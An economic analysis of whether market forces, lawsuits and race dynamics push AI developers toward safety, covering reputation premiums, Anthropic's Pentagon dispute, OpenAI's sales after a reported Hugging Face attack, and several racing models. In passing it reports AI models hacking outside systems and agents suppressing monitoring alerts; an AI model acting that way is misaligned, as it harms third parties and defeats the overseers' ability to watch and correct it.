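The claim that safety sells to customers assumes that buyers can observe which developer is safer, that they will pay more for the safer one, and that rivals can't easily copy it. Buyers can observe only part of a developer's safety practice. A bank, for example, can read the terms of use, count how often a model refuses legitimate requests, and notice if its own data leaks. But it can't see how well the developer protects its model weights or monitors its test systems, and the outside audits that might reveal this are new and limited.

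A careful developer also looks fairly easy to imitate. OpenAI announced its outside assessors about a month after Anthropic did, on narrower terms. A customer who doesn't study the terms will give both companies the same credit.

### How a reputation keeps quality up

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked why a company would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. In their model, customers learn a product's quality only after buying it. If it is worse than promised, they tell one another and never buy from that company again, so a company that cheats saves money once and loses all its later sales.

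Losing later sales is a punishment only if those sales are profitable, so customers have to pay more than good quality costs to produce. Klein and Leffler call the extra a premium. The company keeps quality up if

π ÷ r ≥ s

π is the yearly premium, r is the yearly return that the owners require, and s is the one-time saving from cutting quality. The left side is the present value of receiving the premium every year from next year on.

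Suppose a developer could save $2 billion this year by skipping safety work, and its owners require a 10% return. It will do the work if customers pay a premium of at least $200 million a year, because that income is worth $2 billion today. If the premium is only $100 million a year, the developer makes more money by cheating.

Rivals would normally undercut a company that charges more than its costs. Klein and Leffler argue that companies instead compete for this premium by spending on things that become worthless if the company loses its reputation, such as advertising a brand name. The premium repays that spending, and customers who see the spending know the company has something to lose.

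Customers in the model always find out about a cheat after one purchase, which is unrealistic for AI safety. A developer could neglect the security of its test systems for years before anyone noticed. If customers have a probability q of finding out each year, and the developer saves s every year until they do, the premium has to be at least r × s ÷ q. The $200 million in the example becomes $4 billion a year if the annual chance of discovery is 5%, and $20 billion if it is 1%.

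A developer that would lose profit because customers left after a scandal has the same incentive to be careful as one that is paid extra for safety, even if its customers bought the model only because it writes good code. Whether customers pay more for a careful developer and whether they leave a careless one are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### What Anthropic's customers pay for

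Anthropic looks like good evidence that caution helps an AI developer win customers. It tries to attract businesses by emphasising safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that by September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 had spent $10 million or more.

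Existing customers also spent far more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that this means a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left.

These figures show that businesses like Claude, but not why. Surveys of buyers mostly suggest that the reason is performance. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* from the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported that businesses changed models mainly for better performance rather than lower prices, and that only 11% had switched developers in the previous year. Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, surveyed 100 technology chiefs the same year and found that security and cost were becoming more important relative to accuracy. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic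 and Andreessen Horowitz has one in OpenAI, and both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. The "security" that such buyers want is also mostly protection for their own data, which a developer can provide without researching catastrophic risks.

The way Claude spreads through a company also favours qualities that users can see, such as how well it handles spreadsheets. The New Republic reports that Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who try Claude on their own then press for it at work.

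Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether customers were paying for safety or for model quality. Its safety stance didn't weaken that summer, yet growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to models, saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected sales to recover because the next version, Opus 5.5, was better. If customers were paying mainly for caution, a few disappointing models should have mattered less.

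Revenue depends heavily on new models, with more than 80% in a recent quarter coming from models less than six months old. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. In trying to please customers who want the safest developer, such a company risks losing those who want the best model.

Price explains less of customers' choice of model. Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, but many customers still pay extra for Claude. On the developer platform Vercel, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, while Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic therefore handled less than half of the traffic, so its customers paid on average at least about twice as much per unit of text as users of other models.

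That is the kind of premium Klein and Leffler's model requires, though it probably rewards coding ability more than safety. It also hasn't produced much profit yet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue in the third, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing. Most of what Anthropic could lose in a scandal is profit it hasn't earned yet.

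### The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon, a large customer, understood how Anthropic's caution would limit its use of Claude and objected. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it rejected the Pentagon's demand for permission for "all lawful use".

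On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk four days later. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received this label before, and that Anthropic's executives thought it could cost billions of dollars.

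Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. She found that the law behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, didn't apply to a supplier enforcing its terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public views, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

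The other law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's motives. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing national-security work.

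Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts. Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

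The contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Contractors that drop Claude could cost the company much more, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so any damage was small compared with its growth. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

The ruling may discourage other developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But the dispute was about forbidden uses, and a developer could release models slowly, fund safety research and allow external audits without refusing any Pentagon request.

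### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's revenue in 2026 is a test of whether customers leave after a scandal. On 21 July the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, its worst known safety failure. The Business Times reported a revenue run rate of over $40 billion in mid-August. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, OpenAI's sales grew by up to three-quarters in less than seven weeks.

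The higher figure is doubtful, because a later Hindustan Times report implies only about $50 billion at the end of September. The two outlets may have counted different things, or one of them may be wrong. But even $50 billion would mean sales grew after the attack.

This growth doesn't prove that incidents are harmless to a developer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a popular new model could hide a large loss of trust. Measuring the damage would require knowing how much Astra would have sold without the attack. Businesses also take months to change suppliers, so some may still leave. Others may have kept OpenAI but given it less sensitive work.

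The attack also came from an internal test with weaker safeguards than the public service, so a customer could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT was no more dangerous to use than before. Some customers may have seen the attack as a sign of how capable OpenAI's next model would be. They might react very differently if a model destroyed their own files.

The figures are evidence against the idea that the market quickly punishes a careless developer. OpenAI's failure was public and serious, and rivals were selling similar products. Yet an executive deciding in October whether to pay for better-isolated test systems couldn't have cited lost sales as a reason to do so.

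### Lawsuits and federal inquiries

Governments responded more slowly than customers, who had kept buying. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September and sued it on 16 November, four months after the attack.

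Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and said this was one of 80 known incidents (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

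Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, or about two minutes of revenue at a $50 billion annual run rate. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. If a court did that here for a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

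The rest of his request could cost OpenAI more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If a judge ordered secure test environments and better monitoring, OpenAI would have to pay for precautions that a more careful company had already bought, and would lose some of its cost advantage.

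The suit may also discourage openness. Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models were harder to supervise. A developer that looks for such problems and publishes them gives prosecutors more evidence than one that never looks. Courts could limit this effect by treating honest disclosure as a sign of care, but Bonta's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little.

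In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Both companies' models had hacked into outside systems, so the FTC had reason to include Anthropic despite its reputation for caution. The inquiry would reward care only if the FTC ended up treating the two companies differently.

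### Boeing and BP

In older industries, the full cost of a safety failure took years to appear. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion. It lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, although the pandemic and later problems contributed.

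Some of the commercial pressure behind the design looks small by comparison. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, according to a US House committee's 2020 report. That gave Boeing a reason to play down a new flight-control system that pilots would have needed to learn about.

BP paid more for the April 2010 explosion on its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. By 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion. A settlement with the US government and five states accounted for roughly $20 billion, but BP agreed to it only in 2015 and could spread most of the payments over about 15 years. At a 10% discount rate, equal payments over 15 years are worth about half their total.

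Little of the punishment for Boeing or BP came from customers. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing faced a wait of years for planes from Airbus, its only large rival. Drivers could easily switch from BP to another station, but few did. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) found that BP stations sold 4.2% less fuel in the month after the spill and that their margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon. Margins fell less where BP had advertised its "Beyond Petroleum" environmental campaign more heavily before the spill. The campaign protected BP's reputation without making its wells any safer. The argument that safety attracts customers therefore has to show that companies can't get the same benefit from advertising alone.

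Boeing and BP show how expensive a disaster can be, but not whether neglecting safety loses money on average. Suppose 100 companies each save $1 billion by neglecting safety, and five of them have disasters that cost $20 billion each. Together the companies save $100 billion and lose $100 billion, so on average they break even. Someone who studied only the five disasters would conclude that neglect had cost each company $19 billion. People study Boeing and BP because they had disasters, and companies that took similar risks and got lucky rarely appear in business-school cases.

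### When a rival has the accident

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf for about five months, which also hurt oil companies that had nothing to do with the spill.

A careful AI developer can lose the rewards of its caution because of an incident involving another company's model. Anthropic told investors that even if its own models caused no harm, a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business.

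Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of an accident bad enough to ruin the market for all of them. The chance of at least one such accident in a given year is 9.6%. If one developer spends enough to eliminate its own risk, the chance falls only to 7.8%, and its four rivals get the same reduction without paying for it.

Rivals' accidents also weaken the incentive to be careful in Klein and Leffler's model, because a company has less reason to protect a premium it may lose anyway. In the earlier example, a developer with a 5% yearly chance of discovery needed a premium of $4 billion a year to stay careful. If a rival's accident also has a 7.8% chance of ending the premium each year, the developer needs about $7.7 billion a year.

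Because AI developers share a reputation, a careful one has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. If it publishes a safety method, it gives up some advantage but may protect its sales.

### Losses beyond what a developer can pay

BP was rich enough to pay $65 billion for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining costs. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argues that a company ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets when it decides how careful to be, because it can't lose more than that.

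Suppose an AI accident would cause $2 trillion of harm, and the developer responsible has $200 billion to lose. A precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society (0.5% of $2 trillion) but only $1 billion to the developer (0.5% of $200 billion). If it costs $3 billion, the developer won't pay for it, even if the courts work perfectly.

The result depends partly on the legal rule. In the example, the developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care would pay nothing. Taking the precaution would then spare it the whole 1% chance of losing $200 billion, so it would spend up to $2 billion. It still wouldn't take a precaution costing $3 billion, but negligence rules can lead a company that couldn't pay for the full harm to take more care. They work only if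 a court can say what reasonable care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

The gap narrows as developers grow, since a company worth $1 trillion has more to lose than one worth $10 billion. It never closes for the accidents that worry safety researchers most, such as human extinction, because no one could collect damages if everyone, including the developer's owners, were dead.

Insurance could make developers pay for some of this risk in advance. An insurer that could tell careful companies from careless ones would charge the careful ones less. Before the insurer's own costs, $10 billion of cover should cost about $100 million a year for a developer with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, and about $200 million for one with a 2% chance. The careful developer would save about $100 million a year, whether or not an accident happened. If insurers would sell only $1 billion of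 cover, the saving would fall to about $10 million.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It called the market for AI insurance nascent and said it might not find insurance for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. It also warned that the limits in its contracts with customers may not protect it: "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient," as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

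Insurers also lack the records they would need to price developers by safety. A car insurer can use millions of past claims to work out who drives safely, but there has never been a catastrophic AI accident to learn from. An insurer that can't judge developers' safety has to charge them all about the same, and a developer with cheap insurance may then take less care because the insurer would pay for part of the damage.

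The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each plant's operator must buy private insurance up to a set amount, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to a limit. This makes more money available for victims and gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

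## How competition changes the best choice

A developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. In the earlier invented example, permanently losing some customers to a rival raised the break-even threshold for a delay from 5 percentage points to about 18. If every rival waited too, those customers would have no better product to switch to, and the threshold would stay at 5 points. A developer that can't count on its rivals to wait may race, which means developing faster than it would choose to if its rivals had to keep the same pace.

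### Two developers and a payoff table

Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a model carefully or cut the testing and release sooner. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars, again using invented figures, and applies equally to the rival.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts care | 12 | 4 |

Each developer earns $10 billion if both are careful, but only $4 billion if both cut care. Yet whatever its rival does, a developer earns $2 billion more by cutting care, so both cut it and earn $4 billion each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

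Trust alone doesn't help here, because a developer that is certain of its rival's care still earns more by cheating. The payoffs have to change as well. Askell and colleagues write the condition for being careful as

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

p is the probability that the rival will be careful. a is the profit when both are careful, b is what a careful developer earns against a careless rival, c is what a careless developer earns against a careful rival, and d is the profit when both cut care. Care becomes more likely as p, a and b rise, and as c and d fall.

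Suppose customers are slow to switch, so a developer that cuts care while its rival stays careful earns $8 billion instead of $12 billion, and the careful rival earns $3 billion instead of $2 billion. Each developer then does better by being careful if the chance that the other will be careful is above one-third. If both also earned $12 billion instead of $10 billion when both were careful, that chance would only need to be above one-fifth. If each earned only $2 billion when both were careless, perhaps because an accident would ruin the whole market, being careful would be better whatever the other did.

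A common rule can have the same effect on the original table. With a $3 billion fine for cutting care, a careless developer would earn $9 billion or $1 billion, and a careful one would earn $10 billion or $2 billion.

Developers also face the same rivals year after year. If the original game repeated annually, and each developer responded to cheating by permanently cutting care, a developer that cheated would gain $2 billion in the first year and lose $6 billion every year after. Cheating would leave a company worse off if its owners require an annual return below 300%. Askell and colleagues expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier for this reason, but they warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. A developer that got far enough ahead in one year would not need to fear retaliation.

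Some industries have cooperated on safety. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties.

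### Closer rivals, more rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a one-time race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfectly safe). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

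Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader has an ability of 0.8 and the other team 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, its score would drop below 0.5, and the weaker team could win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's ability were 0.7, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

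When more teams compete, the best two are usually closer in ability. If each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the best two from one-third to one-sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Teams behave more safely when they mind losing less. If the leader in the first example valued a safe victory by the other team half as much as its own, it could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

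Surprisingly, disaster is less likely when no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. A team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide it, while a team without that information expects the same cut to improve its odds only slightly. With five teams, this benefit almost disappears because so many rivals make the race close anyway, and the chance of disaster is 80% rather than 83%.

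### Three developers and a prize

The earlier model of how much safety research can achieve has only one developer. A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds rivals to it.

There are now three developers, each putting 5% of its computing power into safety research. Each chooses a share for capability research, keeps that share fixed until its AI beats top human experts, and uses the rest to serve customers.

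As before, waiting reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up. Each of the three developers creates a third of that danger, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

The developers also compete for commercial leadership, which makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. Arriving first helps a developer win it but doesn't guarantee it. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

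A month's delay lowers a racing developer's expected payoff by about 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by about another 2.5% because the developer is less likely to win the prize. The delay makes only that developer's third of the work safer, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three developers would reduce the danger by at least about 8.3% (three times 2.75%). If a common rule makes all three wait together, their chances of winning don't change and all of the work becomes safer. Waiting is then worthwhile if a month's delay reduces the danger by at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the reduction needed without the rule.

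In general, a racing developer accepts another month if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is the hazard that a month's delay removes, N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly return that their owners require. κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one-half. (V is measured in cumulative hazard, which is not the same as percentage points of probability. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a V of 8.3% takes 0.083 off that total.)

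When the racing developers put 5% of their computing power into safety, they put half into capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would cut capability research to 0.06% and extend the time to finish to 69 months. The table shows the chance of catastrophe and what happens if every developer has to put more into safety.

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Catastrophe risk when racing | Catastrophe risk under a common rule |
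|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research cuts the racing risk by less than a third, partly because developers respond by speeding up. In the last row, they put all the computing power not required for safety into capability research and leave none for customers.

Few companies would agree to extend an 18-month schedule to almost six years. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75% but far above 5.8%.

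More competitors make the race more dangerous, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Two developers would take 27.7 months and face a 53% risk, while four would put everything except the safety share into capability research and face an 81% risk.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the three developers would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%. This would close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but the share depends on what changes first. If each developer first had to count all the danger its own work created, the risk would already fall to 33%, and ending the reward for speed after that would close only 39% of the gap. The reward for speed and the uncounted danger make each other worse, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more willing to rush for the prize.

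### If only one developer slows down

A developer that slows down alone improves safety much less than a rule that applied to all developers would. The table shows what happens when one of Gan's three developers holds its capability research to a lower share and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one holds back | Risk if all three do |
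|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. But the restrained developer achieves only 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone, slightly less than its one-third share of the industry. Its restraint still helps, but most of the danger comes from companies it doesn't control.

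Gan's formulas can also be used to estimate how restraint affects the developer's expected payoff. At a 10% research share, the developer finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 20%. But the chance that a market still exists rises from 25% to 32%, so the developer roughly breaks even. At a 0.06% share, it finishes about four years behind, has about a 1% chance of winning the prize, and loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. A developer that believes the danger is this high therefore loses almost nothing through mild restraint, but loses substantially if it adopts extreme restraint alone.

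The White House accord commits its signatories to controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so it doesn't slow this race. A developer that kept every promise in it would still be less likely to win the prize if it waited another month. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't remove this reason to hurry.

Audits might still make the race safer. If they made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept to their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But in Gan's model, developers would respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

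Gan finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace under a common rule, or if they all published every capability finding immediately. With immediate publication, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its research created. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and what they do publish also helps foreign rivals.

### Where Gan's numbers come from and when they fail

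The 18 months and the 75% are the same AI Futures Project judgments as before. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the prize to produce that result. So the model shows how much a head start would have to pay for profit-seeking developers to go that fast, but it doesn't prove that developers race.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would cut it to 3.8%. Without the rule, developers would still race, but their bar for accepting another month's delay would be about 7 times higher than under the rule, instead of 33 times.

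If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no prize reproduces the assumed pace, because developers would go faster than that even without one. They want their money sooner, and each ignores two-thirds of the danger. The 5% to 10% estimates from surveys of AI researchers fall in this range, though the surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed race.

The fit also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. In that case, finishing sooner avoids so much exposure to dangerous models that waiting loses much of its value. If the prize keeps its original strength, developers in these shorter races go as fast as they can. If safety research produced nothing, even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

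The model also leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers along the way. It can't represent a six-week delay like Anthropic's because each developer's research share is fixed throughout.

### When two companies can keep to a slower pace

Real developers can respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither company controls and that is slower than a company's top speed. There is no danger until one company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

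The two companies can advance together, only as fast as safety knowledge grows. If one moves ahead, the other races until it catches up. The leader can't keep its advantage by staying where it is, and racing further puts its own future profits at greater risk.

Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, pacing development to match it would raise profits by 5% a year. Pacing together is then worth more than racing together if racing adds a risk equivalent to at least about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

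Two competing companies may not keep to an agreed slower pace, because each might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that the two can't sustain a slower pace when the danger is low. When it is moderate, they may both race or both go slower, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace but not a race. Faster progress in safety and more patient owners also favour going slower. But a race remains possible even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can.

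This is the most encouraging result for voluntary restraint, since it needs no regulator and no goodwill. But both companies must see the danger in the same way, because a company that thinks the danger is low has little reason to hold back.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a developer releases a model six months after building it, and rivals see its progress only then, it can gain a six-month lead before anyone reacts. A longer lag makes this more tempting. Developers have unreleased models, including one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting how quickly a company is advancing internally, as METR did at Anthropic.

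*Racing to the Precipice* models teams that race only once. In that model, learning a rival's ability raises the risk because it only tells teams how much safety to cut. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can also use this information to check on each other.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a study by Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors, which found that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

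### Cheaper computing power

The price of chips also affects how developers balance speed and safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its AI perform better and making it safer. When computing power is cheaper, developers can afford more of both, but better performance can also make the AI harder to keep safe.

For two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if

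θ > α ÷ β

α measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and β measures the same for performance. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling the computing power for both uses lowers that chance to about 88% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 91% if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so it isn't clear whether falling chip prices make the race safer or more dangerous.

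Jensen and colleagues find that a cloud company or government can do harm by offering the more careful developer a modest discount on computing power, because the other developer may cut safety to keep up. A very large discount works better. Once rivals can no longer compete, the favoured developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety instead of performance. This assumes that the developer wants performance only in order to win. If better performance were valuable in itself, the developer might keep improving it even without rivals.

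These findings come from solving the model with many different sets of numbers, so they are patterns and not proofs.

### An AI race with real people

In all these models, developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies, and 340 people finished the experiment.

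In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had done so. For a player who always chose unsafe development, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

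The 90% group faced a temptation much like the one in the payoff table. In a typical nine-round game, two players who always chose safely would earn about 59 units each, and two who always chose unsafely could expect about 7 each. But a player who made just one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units.

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 58% of the time. They did so 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

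The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the warning from Askell and colleagues that distrust between developers can reinforce itself.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and barely (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's previous move. After an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another than those who were behind. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing with new players.

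The experiment also differs greatly from the situation of a real AI company. Its players competed for £2 over about ten rounds and could see every move their rival made. They had no customers, regulators or reputation to think about. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Real executives might be more careful because the stakes are much higher, or less careful because other people would bear most of the harm.

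### When competition makes developers more careful

Competition can also improve safety. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a rival, so developers have a reason to compete on reliability. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. In their model, θ is low or negative for such a product, and developers give up little performance by making it safer.

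Drug companies also want to be first to market, but competition hasn't pushed their safety standards dangerously low. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs too expensive to sell. Companies can then compete hard without endangering people, because none of them can gain much by going below the minimum safety standard.

A monopolist has no rival to race, but its customers have no other developer to switch to. Askell and colleagues expect that a company sure of remaining the only developer would still have some market incentive to be safe, but a weaker one. Gan's formula leaves out customers, so it misses this problem. With one developer, it gives the same slow pace as the common rule.

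Even that pace might be too fast for the public. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profit, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. A rule that the industry wrote for itself could end the race and still allow too much risk. It could also keep out new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention similarly warn that such intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

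Whether more competition makes AI safer depends on the type of danger. Competition helps with mistakes that customers notice, because they can switch to a rival. They are unlikely to notice weak security around an unreleased model, so little counters the pressure to be first.

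## What rivals have done to developers' safety commitments

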